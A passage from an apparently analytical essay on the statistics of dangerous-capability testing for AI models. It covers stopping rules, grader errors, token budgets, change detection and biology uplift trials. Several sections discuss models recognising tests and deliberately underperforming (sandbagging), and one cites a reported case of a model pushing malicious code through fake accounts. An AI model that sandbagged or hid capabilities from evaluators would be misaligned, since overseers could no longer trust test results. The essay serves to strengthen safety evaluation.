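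If q is 5%, the miss rate in the running example is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 90%, or about 4.6%, which is 46 times the stated cap of 0.1%. Lowering m to zero would still leave a miss rate of 4.5%. Lowering f raises the miss rate slightly, because a test that clears more safe models also clears more dangerous models that look safe. With unlimited trials, m and f both approach zero and the miss rate approaches q, which is 5% here.

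Poor elicitation may also hide only part of a model's ability. If it halves a dangerous model's success rate to 5%, Wald's test clears that model 30% of the time, and the overall miss rate is about 1.6%. More trials can help if the tester also lowers the success rate that counts as dangerous to 5%. In general, the overall miss rate is the probability of clearance averaged over the success rates a dangerous model might show under test.

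### Capped computing budgets

A trial ends when the model has used up its token budget. If the task needs more tokens than that, the model fails every time for the same reason, even if the trial is repeated forty times.

AISI ran frontier models with a wide range of token budgets to see how much the limit affects their results. Models solved about 8% of its narrow hacking tasks only once the budget reached 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. On software engineering tasks, increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25%. AISI also estimated the longest task, measured in human working time, that the strongest models complete 80% of the time. It rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million.

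The number of tokens a model needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. A cap on tokens therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, including attacks on whole networks.

A tester with 200 million tokens can run 80 trials of 2.5 million or 4 trials of 50 million. Eighty failures satisfy Wald's test, but they show only that the model fails on the small budget. Four failures on the large budget are weak evidence, because a model with a 10% success rate would fail all four trials 66% of the time. For AISI's hacking tasks, testers have little need to choose between more trials and a larger budget, since 80 trials on the large budget would cost about $800. Running that many trials with enough tokens is much harder for tasks like those in Epoch AI's MirrorCode,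 where a model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild an existing program.

AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a budget that was adequate for last year's model may be too small to show much of what this year's can do. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by raising the budget until the model stops solving harder tasks. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. If performance is still rising at the cap, the score is only a lower bound, and a tester should not clear a model based on it.

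### Graders that overlook successes

If a grader recognises 80% of real successes and never mistakes a failure for a success, it will record a model that succeeds in 10% of trials as succeeding in 8% on average. The 175-trial design then has a 1.2% chance of clearing that model, twelve times the 0.1% cap.

A tester who knows the 80% figure can correct for it by comparing apparent rates of 8% and 1.6%. Clearing a model then takes 102 straight failures instead of 80. If the grader also makes false positives, the apparent rate is f + p(s − f), where p is the true rate, s is the grader's sensitivity, and f is its false-positive rate.

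Usually the tester has to estimate the grader's accuracy too. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this situation, with the null hypothesis that the model is unsafe. People label a small set of answers, and an AI judge scores both that set and a much larger one. The tester estimates the judge's accuracy by comparing its scores with the human labels on the small set. The pass mark then allows for uncertainty in those estimates as well as for sampling error in the large set.

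Applied to the running example, their formula shows how little a large number of judged trials can achieve. Say people label 100 trials and find 10 successes, of which the judge catches 8, and the judge also counts 1 of the 90 failures as a success. A dangerous model's apparent rate is then 9%. With a 0.1% cap on misses and 10,000 judged trials, the tester may clear the model if the judge reports successes in fewer than 3.9% of them. A million judged trials would raise this limit only to 4.0%. If the tester knew the judge's accuracy exactly, the limit would be 8.1% with just 10,000 trials. (The formula uses a bell-curve approximation, which is rough with only ten real successes.)

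Feng and colleagues call this loss the "Oracle Gap". All the practical methods they compared did worse than a test in which the judge's error rates were known exactly. Labelling more trials by hand narrows the gap, but a model that rarely succeeds provides few successes to label, so the tester may have to use successes from another model.

Two different graders can both have an average sensitivity of 80%. One misses a fifth of every model's successes, which the tester can correct for. The other recognises every success by four out of five dangerous models but none by the fifth, perhaps because that model solves the task in a way nobody anticipated. With the second grader, q is 20%, and the tester can reduce it only by reading the transcripts or changing the scoring.

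### Models that recognise tests

A model may also perform differently because it detects that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien uses the title phrase for a model's ability to detect tests, and "sandbagging" for underperforming on capability tests.

Models now recognise tests more often. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported rates of 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for an experimental model. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that Mythos Preview made about 30% more remarks about being in a test than Claude Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic attributed that rise mostly to more refusals and to a change in how the model words them. Counts of remarks also leave out any model that recognises a test without mentioning it.

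None of these figures is an estimate of q, because a model can recognise a test and still do its best. Most of the evidence that recognition changes results concerns models' behaviour rather than their abilities. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research said in Claude Sonnet 4.5's safety report that it could not rule out that test awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they recognised the test. If two expert teams cannot settle this question for behaviour they have observed, it will be at least as hard to settle for an ability that nobody has seen.

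The effect of test recognition on a stopping rule depends on whether recognition varies from trial to trial. Suppose a dangerous model recognises a random 20.6% of trials as tests and deliberately fails them. Its success rate falls from 10% to 7.9%, about the same loss as with the 80% grader, and the tester can allow for it. If the model recognises the whole evaluation as a test, it fails every trial, and the tester clears it after 80 trials.

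Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses this possibility in the first claim of its misalignment section, "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". In his review, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the evidence as models' poor performance on tests of hidden reasoning and concealed action. He objects that a model with such abilities might also underperform on these tests, but thinks the claim is probably true for now.

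Anthropic acknowledges in the same document that covert capabilities may be stronger, and test recognition more common, than it believes. As Mowshowitz notes, it also concedes that many of its other claims would fail if it is wrong about this. A reader therefore can't treat those claims as independent and multiply their failure probabilities.

### Can an evaluation set an upper bound?

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can show that a model has a capability but can never put an upper limit on what it can do. Their main reasons are that nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out a model's full ability, and that better tools or further training can turn earlier failures into successes.

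GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one type in a hacking benchmark. With better software around it, the same model exploited 71% of them with one attempt at each, and all of them with several.

AISI's results support the premise about better tools, since a larger token budget alone turned many failures into successes. They slightly weaken the other premise, because a tester can now plot performance against budget and see whether it has levelled off. This is a principled check on one part of elicitation, but it doesn't show whether a different prompt or another round of training would raise performance further.

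Barnett and Thiergart are right that failures can't prove an upper limit, but they also deny that failures alone provide strong evidence. Whether failures do so depends on q. A long run of them can divide the odds of danger by nearly 20 if q is 5%, but by less than 2 if q is 50%. Barnett and Thiergart could reply that nobody knows q, and they would have a good case when a model has unfamiliar abilities.

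They are more hopeful about assessing misuse by people than about assessing what models might do on their own. To assess misuse, testers only have to be better than attackers at drawing out the capability. Testers may manage this against amateurs, especially with a version of the model that doesn't refuse, but probably not against a state. They also lose this advantage if attackers get the model's weights. A model acting on its own, however, might use abilities that no human tester had drawn out.

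Joshua Clymer's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025), published by Redwood Research, sets out the conditions for such a bound. For misuse, the testers must be at least as capable as the attackers they represent. Clymer's example is a hundred full-time contractors in place of lone-wolf terrorists. AISI's results suggest the testers also need a comparable token budget, because skilled contractors with a small budget could still do worse than an amateur with a large one. The bound also holds only while the model and the methods available to attackers stay the same.

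Clymer treats the possibility that the model itself holds back as a separate problem. Prompting a version trained to help with everything is enough if three premises hold:

1. The developer has listed the plausible reasons for underperformance, such as an aversion to harmful tasks or a habit of imitating human limitations.
2. Training the model to be helpful removes the kinds of underperformance that occur across many tasks.
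3. The model is unlikely to underperform selectively on the few tasks that matter most.

The second premise is plausible for ordinary refusals, which appear throughout training. Showing that the first list is complete is harder. For the third, Clymer relied partly on the judgement that models were not yet capable of such selective behaviour. Models increasingly recognise tests, which weakens that judgement but does not refute it, and Anthropic's August report reached a similar conclusion about much stronger models.

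Clymer also suggests looking for scores that fall below the trend from earlier models, or for failures on tasks that should be easy. AISI's later results make both signs harder to interpret. Newer models did worse than older ones on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, so unexpected failures are fairly common. The trend was also about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. And once models have nearly mastered a test, their scores have little room to keep rising. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability.

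If selective underperformance remains plausible, the developer can fine-tune the model by training it further on the dangerous task. Clymer argues that this works if a model that holds back on the test would also hold back on the training tasks, if the training penalises it for doing so, and if the penalty removes the behaviour. The first condition is less likely to hold when there are few tasks. If ten dangerous tasks are split evenly between training and testing, and the model holds back on only one, there is a 50% chance that the task is not in the training set.

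The penalty also requires somebody who can recognise or demonstrate good performance. Barnett and Thiergart note that nobody has training examples for capabilities beyond those of people. Fine-tuning is therefore most trustworthy for skills that experts already have. A developer can check fine-tuning by deliberately building a model that hides a skill and seeing whether training recovers it, but Clymer warns that a model that learned by itself to hide a skill may respond differently.

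### Lowering the floor

Positive controls, models known to have the capability, provide the most direct evidence about q. To show with 95% confidence that q is below 5%, a tester needs to detect the capability in 59 control models out of 59. Showing that q is below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 control models, again with no misses. Nobody has that many, and repeated runs on one control don't count as separate models. A tester can set an overall miss rate of 0.1% as a target, but can't demonstrate it with positive controls.

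A second team helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose each of two teams has a q of 5%, and the tester clears a model only when both do. If their systematic errors are unrelated, both fail to see the capability in 0.25% of dangerous models. If half of each team's 5% comes from a shared cause, such as a budget cap imposed by the developer, both fail to see it in about 2.6%. False alarms increase because a safe model now has to pass twice. With f at 10% for each team, up to 19% of safe models would stay flagged.

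A team's independence depends largely on its access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based entirely on Anthropic's own document, so its reviewers could find flaws in the reasoning but were poorly placed to notice faulty data. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers provided their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning.

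In March 2026 METR, an outside reviewer, disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how likely Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 was to detect a problem, since the model might have recognised that it was being tested. In November, with extensive access to non-public data, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

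A safety margin protects against elicitation that draws out only part of an ability. If the tester believes that poor elicitation could at most halve the success rate, they should set the dangerous rate at 5% instead of 10%, and a fixed design then needs more than 700 trials. But GPT-4 Turbo's result rose fourteenfold, and a margin that large would lower the dangerous rate to 0.7%. This is below the safe rate, so no number of trials would make the running example work.

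The tester can instead build the margin into task difficulty, and clear a model only if it also fails at much easier tasks. AISI's figures suggest that a tester who is limited to 2.5 million tokens per trial, but worries about attacks that take a person 14 hours, should look for failures on tasks that take about 2 hours. Since newer models gain more from extra tokens, the margin may have to be wider next year.

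### Putting the floor into the stopping rule

The table applies the formula for the overall miss rate to four values of m, with f at 10%. The trial counts are Wald's approximations from the sequential test.

| Misses from chance alone (m) | Average trials, safe model | Overall misses, q = 5% | Overall misses, q = 1% | Overall misses, q = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34 | 14% | 10.8% | 10.1% |
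| 1% | 75 | 5.5% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 115 | 4.6% | 1.0% | 0.19% |
| 0.01% | 155 | 4.5% | 0.91% | 0.10% |

With q at 5%, lowering m from 1% to 0.1% takes 40 more trials and prevents slightly less than one miss per hundred dangerous models. The next 40 trials prevent less than one per thousand. Lowering q from 5% to 4% through better elicitation prevents nine per thousand. A sensible rule is to set m at about a tenth of q and use any remaining time for elicitation. By this rule, the running example's 0.1% cap suits a tester whose q is about 1%.

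Someone who uses the expected-cost rule should replace the likelihood ratio with

q + (1 − q) × likelihood ratio,

and then apply the rule as before. If q is 5% and L × prior odds is 10, this takes 35 straight failures instead of 28. If the product is 19, it takes 70 instead of 35. At 20 or above, no number of failures is enough, so a tester with L = 100 and even prior odds should know before the first trial that these trials can't justify clearance.

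The tester should therefore write down q and the reasons for it, along with m and f. The value of q will be partly guesswork. Anthropic (2025) conceded in a pilot risk report that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation. Publishing a range for q, such as 2% to 10%, would show readers how this uncertainty affects the verdict. If even the low end of the range exceeds the tolerated miss rate, the tester can improve the elicitation or return a verdict of "not cleared", which leaves the release decision to be made on precautionary grounds.

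Other discoveries may raise q, even though more trials can't lower it. After the hacking-test incidents came to light, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, citing increased uncertainty. A tester who learns that a grader or a budget cap hid successes in one evaluation should raise q for every other evaluation that used the same grader or cap, including those already used to clear a model.

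## Detecting a capability that appears during development

A clearance can become wrong even if the testers made no mistake, because developers keep training the model, improve its tools and raise its computing budget. A later checkpoint may succeed where an earlier one failed, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview on AISI's Cooling Tower network. Better software can have the same effect even if the model's weights stay fixed.

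Wald's test assumes that the success rate stays the same across trials. If the rate may rise partway through, the tester has a change-detection problem. The results follow one distribution up to some unknown trial and another after it, and the tester wants an alarm soon after the change but not before it. The detection delay is the number of trials between the change and the alarm, and an alarm that comes before any change is a false alarm. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, explain that a "trigger-happy" rule raises too many false alarms, while a rule that tries too hard to avoid them reacts late.

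### How old failures hide a new capability

Suppose a safe model fails 70 trials in a row, which brings its score in Wald's test to −5.96. A new checkpoint then has a 10% success rate. The score now rises by 0.0843 per trial on average, but it has to rise by 8.26 to reach the alarm boundary at 2.30. That takes about 98 trials, compared with about 27 if the score had started at zero.

The test clears this dangerous model about 43% of the time. Ten more failures are enough to clear it, and it fails ten times in a row 35% of the time. The rest are runs in which a few successes only delay clearance. The 0.1% cap doesn't apply, because the model had only a 2% chance of success on each of the first 70 trials.

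### Page's CUSUM

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM. The tester adds up the same steps as in Wald's test but never lets the total fall below zero:

new score = max(0, old score + step).

The tester raises an alarm when the score reaches a chosen level, h. Seventy failures leave the score at zero, so if the model becomes dangerous on trial 71, the score starts from zero rather than from a negative total. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows that this score is also the log-likelihood ratio for a change at whichever past moment best fits the data, so the tester doesn't need to know when the change happened.

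CUSUM has no clearance boundary, so it runs until there is an alarm, and even a safe model will eventually set one off. CUSUM is equivalent to starting a new test before every trial, each with only an alarm boundary at h, and stopping when any of them reaches it. If the model stays safe, each test has a probability of at most e^(−h) of ever reaching h. In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that the average wait for a false alarm is then at least e^h trials, so the tester can limit how often false alarms happen by raising h.

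An alarm level of ln(1,000), or 6.91, therefore allows at most one false alarm per 1,000 trials on average. After a change, the score climbs by 0.0843 per trial and reaches that level in about 82 trials. Lowering the level to ln(100) cuts the delay to about 55 trials but allows up to one false alarm per 100 trials on average.

Lorden also proved that when false alarms must be very rare, no other rule with the same limit on false alarms has an appreciably shorter worst-case average delay. The worst case is the longest average delay for any time of change and any set of earlier results. Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this standard (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012, *Quickest Change Detection*).

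The guarantee is very loose in the running example. The table compares it with approximate values calculated for a safe rate of 2% and a dangerous rate of 10%.

| Alarm level | Guaranteed average trials before a false alarm | Actual average | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 30 | 1,050 | 38 |
| ln(100) = 4.61 | 100 | 3,400 | 51 |
| ln(1,000) = 6.91 | 1,000 | 35,000 | 78 |

A tester who can accept one false alarm per 1,000 trials could thus set the level at 3.4 and detect the change about twice as fast. But this assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the tester tries each task ten times in a row, and a safe model always solves 2% of the tasks and never solves the rest. At a level of ln(1,000), five successes in a row are enough for an alarm, so the first solvable task causes a false alarm. This happens after about 500 trials on average, which is fewer than the guaranteed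 1,000 and far fewer than the 35,000 expected with independent trials. Xie and colleagues describe a version of CUSUM for dependent data that uses the probability of each result given the earlier ones, but the tester then has to know how the results depend on one another.

The theory gives a minimum delay that testers can compare their detectors with. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the theory to the words of a single answer, to detect where a language model starts making things up. The minimum delay there is 1.3 tokens, and the paper's detectors have delays well above that.

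### What delay costs, and why CUSUM never clears a model

Raising the alarm level by one unit adds about 12 trials of delay and makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer. Raising it is worthwhile until the extra delay does more harm than the prevented false alarms would. If delay becomes ten times as harmful, the best level falls by about ln(10), or 2.3, and the alarm comes about 27 trials sooner. A developer whose staff already use the model, or who is about to release it to customers, should therefore accept more false alarms than one who withholds each checkpoint from use until testing ends.

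Albert Shiryaev solved the problem exactly for a tester who can put a probability on the change. In the simplest case, each trial has the same small chance, ρ, of being the first one after the change. Before each trial, the tester raises the probability that the change has happened to allow for a new change, then updates it on the result. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that stopping when this probability reaches a fixed threshold minimises the expected delay plus a penalty for a false alarm. When delay does more harm, the relative penalty for a false alarm falls, and so does the threshold.

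In Shiryaev's calculation, a run of failures can also lower the probability of danger only so far. If ρ is 1 in 1,000, each failure multiplies the odds of danger by 0.918, but the chance of a new change keeps adding to them. The two effects balance when the probability is about 1.1%, and no number of failures brings it lower. A tester for whom a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm needs a probability below 1% to clear a model, so they could never clear one that keeps changing.

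The absence of a CUSUM alarm doesn't show that a model lacks a capability, because the score is zero both before the first trial and after a thousand failures. CUSUM also limits only false alarms, whereas Neyman's approach puts the firmest limit on the worse error, which here is a miss. CUSUM counts misses only as delay, and when the average delay is 78 trials, a tester with time for 40 may run out of trials before the alarm. To clear a model, the developer has to freeze the weights, tools and budget, and the tester has to run a test such as Wald's on that fixed version.

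### How testing effort affects early warning

CUSUM repeats trials at one level of difficulty, but testers who follow AI progress also have to decide which tests to build next. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) offer an early theoretical model of that decision in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place all dangers on a single scale and assume that tests never give false positives, so an AI model always fails tests above its own level, and it may fail tests below that level too. Its estimated danger is the highest level at which it passes a test.

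Each part of the scale has a "test sensitivity", the rate at which tests there detect a model that has reached that level. If a model has crossed a threshold, the probability that every test has missed the crossing is e^(−R), where R is the total sensitivity between the threshold and the model's current level. Bova and colleagues use this to calculate how far the estimate falls below the true level, how likely testers are to detect a crossing, and how late they detect it.

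In the illustrations, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and AI advances one unit per step. The weaker set of tests has a sensitivity of about 0.5 throughout. It misses the crossing about 8% of the time (e^(−2.5)) and otherwise detects it after 1.5 steps on average. Tests four times as sensitive cut the average lag to 0.5 steps.

If the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has paid for harder tests, R falls to 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and the weaker tests miss the crossing about 40% of the time. Setting the threshold in the thinly tested part of the scale raises the miss rate above 80%. The opposite mistake, putting nearly all the effort above level 6, adds about one step to the lag and gives testers little warning that models are approaching the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a limited budget between tests near the current frontier and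 tests of more severe dangers. They also argue that starting late requires more spending in less time, because testers will have less evidence of how fast the danger is growing.

The direction of these results is plausible, but the numbers are invented. The formula also assumes that detections at different levels are independent, so it is too optimistic if one cause, such as a small token budget, makes all the tests fail together. The model has no false positives, so more testing always helps, and the model can't be used to weigh false alarms against delay. Bova and colleagues don't expect their assumptions to hold in practice, and they found it hard to infer test sensitivities from published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research.

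*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) bases its simulations partly on real data from METR. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Bova used METR's data to project that this length would double about every 7 months until 2030, and found that a task that takes a person twice as long costs about twice as much to run. Bova then simulated cutting the testing budget by dropping the hardest tasks first, and recorded when testers would notice that models could do tasks that take a person roughly two weeks.

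Budget cuts delayed detection, and sometimes prevented it, when the score added up success rates weighted by difficulty. They caused no such delay with METR's method, which fits a logistic curve to success rates across task lengths. That is a good reason to record each task's difficulty. But the simulated models' success rates also followed a logistic curve, which biased the comparison towards METR's method, and a real model's sudden improvement could still go undetected if it occurred only on long tasks. Bova fitted the inputs to data but didn't check the predicted delays against a capability that testers had actually found late.

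### Few checkpoints and sudden jumps

CUSUM suits a long stream of results, such as daily trials on a product whose tools change every week, but a model in development usually changes in a few large steps. If the tester runs 20 trials on each monthly checkpoint, CUSUM's delay of about 80 trials lasts about four months. Running a complete test on each checkpoint is better. Each test takes 122 trials for a safe model and costs about $1,220 at AISI's average price.

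False alarms accumulate across checkpoints. If each safe checkpoint has a 5.9% chance of a false alarm, testing 20 of them gives about a 70% chance of at least one. The tester can lower the false-alarm rate f for each checkpoint, which makes alarms slower, or treat a first alarm as a reason for closer study.

Even a large change can go undetected when there are only a few observations. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) replayed recordings of AI agents using tools, each eight tasks long, through a monitor designed to detect a rise in the violation rate from 5% to 50%. The monitor stopped 31 of the recordings, after 2.7 tasks on average, but 17 ended without an alarm. The paper concludes that over such short periods developers also need limits on what an agent can access.

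Testers may also look for signs that come before a capability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) describes small language models that abruptly learned during training to continue a sequence from earlier in the text. An internal component that attends to the previous word formed first, and gave a median warning of 975 training steps, about 15% of the run. The training loss, the usual measure of progress, gave only 50. But in an artificial language where this component was useful for other reasons, it raised a false alarm in all ten runs that could not develop the capability. Combining it with an early change in behaviour removed those false alarms. Howe limits the claim to small models and to capabilities with a known precursor, so a tester who wanted such a warning for network attacks would first have to find the precursor.

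Alarm settings may not carry over from one model to another. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), which looked for harmful behaviour rather than capabilities, applied one calibration procedure to four models. One version of its detector flagged all 45 safe checkpoints of Mistral and missed all 8 dangerous checkpoints of Qwen.

For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose measuring the rate of progress, establishing a baseline trend, and checking whether a new model breaks it. This uses results from many models, but a break in the trend takes time to become visible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes a similar objection to a developer's policy of reassessing later versions when they show meaningful new capabilities or a material increase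 in performance: by the time anyone notices a jump, it may be larger than the developer's safeguards can handle. Testing at fixed intervals of training, and after every major change to the tools, avoids relying on someone to notice.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that after a change, developers may have to suspend old guarantees and rebuild them. For a capped miss rate, this means restarting the count from zero, because the old checkpoint's failures don't directly measure the new one's success rate. Under the expected-cost rule, old results can still inform the prior. Suppose the previous checkpoint was almost certainly safe and the tester believes that one update in twenty makes a model dangerous. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, 20 straight failures are enough to clear the new checkpoint, compared with 55 from even prior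 odds. If the tester instead believes that one update in five makes a model dangerous, it takes 38.

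## Uplift trials and precautionary decisions in practice

For biological weapons, the main worry is often what a person could do with a model's help. Testers study this with uplift trials, in which people attempt a task that resembles the harmful one, some with AI and some without. Uplift is usually the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, so an uplift of 2 means AI doubles the rate. "Trial" here refers to the whole experiment, and each participant counts as one attempt.

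### Why the groups are small and testers look only once

A model's attempt at one of AISI's hacking tasks costs about $10, while a person's attempt at laboratory work takes weeks of paid time, a bench and supplies. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial involving such laboratory work, with 39 four-hour sessions scheduled for each of 153 people, or nearly 24,000 hours in all.

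The researchers assigned everyone to a group in a single batch, so stopping early could have saved some weeks but no recruits. To use something like Wald's test, they would have had to run people in waves and check the score after each wave. Each wave would have added about eight weeks, and the models change in that time. Two new models came out during this trial, and the participants with AI got access to both. Testers therefore have good reason to fix the number of people in advance and look at the result once.

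### An early study with GPT-4

OpenAI ran an early uplift trial on biological threats. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. Within each group, it randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Participants answered questions about the steps of creating a biological threat but did no laboratory work.

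OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, and that the effect was too small to be conclusive. A summary on the forum LessWrong was headlined *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, while Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought that even OpenAI's conclusion might overstate its results.

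The size of the study explains much of this disagreement. Suppose 25 of the 50 experts had GPT-4 and 25 did not. With false alarms capped at 5%, the study would have had a 95% chance of detecting an effect only if GPT-4 raised the average score by at least about 0.9 standard deviations, enough to lift a typical expert above 82% of those without it. If the testers also corrected for ten separate outcomes, the effect would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations. "At most" states an upper limit on the effect, and an inconclusive result from groups this small can't support a low limit. "No effect" is an even stronger claim, and Neyman warned against inferring it from a test that failed to detect one.

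### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The trial by Hong and colleagues tested whether people could do hands-on laboratory work. From June to August 2025, people with almost no laboratory experience tried five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless stand-ins. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off, while the other 76 people had only the internet. Neither group was taught how to do the tasks, and both had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

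The main outcome was finishing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The estimated uplift, the ratio of these two rates, is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Other results favored the AI group. It had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest to significance, with 69% succeeding with AI and 55% without. Those with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model and estimated the uplift on a typical task at 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

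Mowshowitz discusses the figure of 1.42 in his review of Anthropic's August report. An uplift of that size doesn't worry him much, because AI speeds up nearly all mental work. He would worry about an uplift of ten, or about people becoming able to do things they couldn't do at all before.

### How large an effect the trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. Using the internet group's actual success rate, the researchers later calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

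The result is still evidence, and a likelihood ratio measures its strength. The table compares various uplifts with no uplift, using the baseline success rate that best fits the data in each case. The last column gives the number of consecutive failures that would be equally strong evidence in the running example.

| Uplift considered dangerous | Odds of danger divided by | Equivalent straight failures |
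|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 | 11 |
| 3 | 7 | 23 |
| 5 | 38 | 43 |

The laboratory trial, in which 153 people worked for eight weeks, gave about as much evidence against a doubling as eleven failed hacking attempts, which would cost about $110 in total. The trial is worth its price because it measures something much closer to the harm, but nobody can repeat it enough times to make the evidence overwhelming.

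Whether the trial is reassuring depends on how large an uplift would be dangerous. Its 95% confidence interval excludes an uplift of 5, which can reassure someone who fears only effects that large and accepts the 2.5% chance of error at the interval's upper end. Under the running example's 0.1% cap on misses, a rough calculation raises the upper limit to between 5 and 6, so the trial no longer excludes an uplift of 5.

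More participants wouldn't remove the trial's systematic errors. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and everyone received four hours of training in using AI. A determined attacker would probably learn to use the models better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Some of the simplifications bias the result in the opposite direction, since the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to combine the steps into one project.

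### Reversing the usual priorities

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that uplift studies should reverse the statistical priorities of behavioural science, because missing a dangerous uplift is worse than raising a false alarm. They want testers to choose the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as 5. Testers would then recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it, with a 5% false-alarm rate. They say most existing studies, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, have too few participants, no proper control group or inconsistent methods.

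Their numbers are less radical than their argument, because they put the same cap on both errors. A study with 95% power misses 5% of dangerous models, which is also the cap on false alarms. This is a large improvement on the customary 80% power, which tolerates four times as many misses as false alarms, but it doesn't put avoiding misses first. The running example does, because it caps misses at 0.1% and false alarms at 10%.

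The next table shows how many people each group needs if 6.6% succeed without AI, as in the laboratory trial. The numbers come from a standard formula, which also gives the 75 people per group that Hong and colleagues planned for, though it is only approximate when few people succeed.

| Uplift to detect | Misses 20%, false alarms 5% | Misses 5%, false alarms 5% | Misses 0.1%, false alarms 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
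| 2 | 250 | 440 | 780 |
| 3 | 80 | 140 | 245 |
| 5 | 28 | 47 | 81 |

The choice of uplift affects the size of the trial far more than the caps do. Going from the caps that Vaccaro and colleagues propose to those in the running example raises the number of people needed by about three-quarters, while lowering the uplift of concern from 5 to 2 multiplies it by more than nine. A trial the size of the laboratory one is almost large enough for an uplift of 5, even under the strictest caps in the table, but far too small for an uplift of 2 under any of them.

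The conclusion therefore depends on the figure of 5, which Vaccaro and colleagues offer only as an example. A ratio is also a poor measure of harm by itself. An increase from one success per million attempts to five is the same fivefold uplift as an increase from 6.6% to 33%, but the consequences are very different. If thousands of people would try, even a doubling from 6.6% could be unacceptable.

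Their treatment of a zero baseline is also a problem, because small groups can produce zeros by chance. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a sign that AI has made a harmless person capable of harm. But suppose 2% of people succeed whether or not they have AI. A trial with 76 people in one group and 77 in the other would still have a 17% chance of producing an infinite ratio. Evaluators should run a larger study before treating such a result as a new capability.

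They rightly advise following a finding of no significant difference with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect beyond limits chosen in advance. Only the upper limit matters for safety, because AI that makes attackers less effective is not a safety concern. The one-sided test against that limit takes "dangerous" as its null hypothesis.

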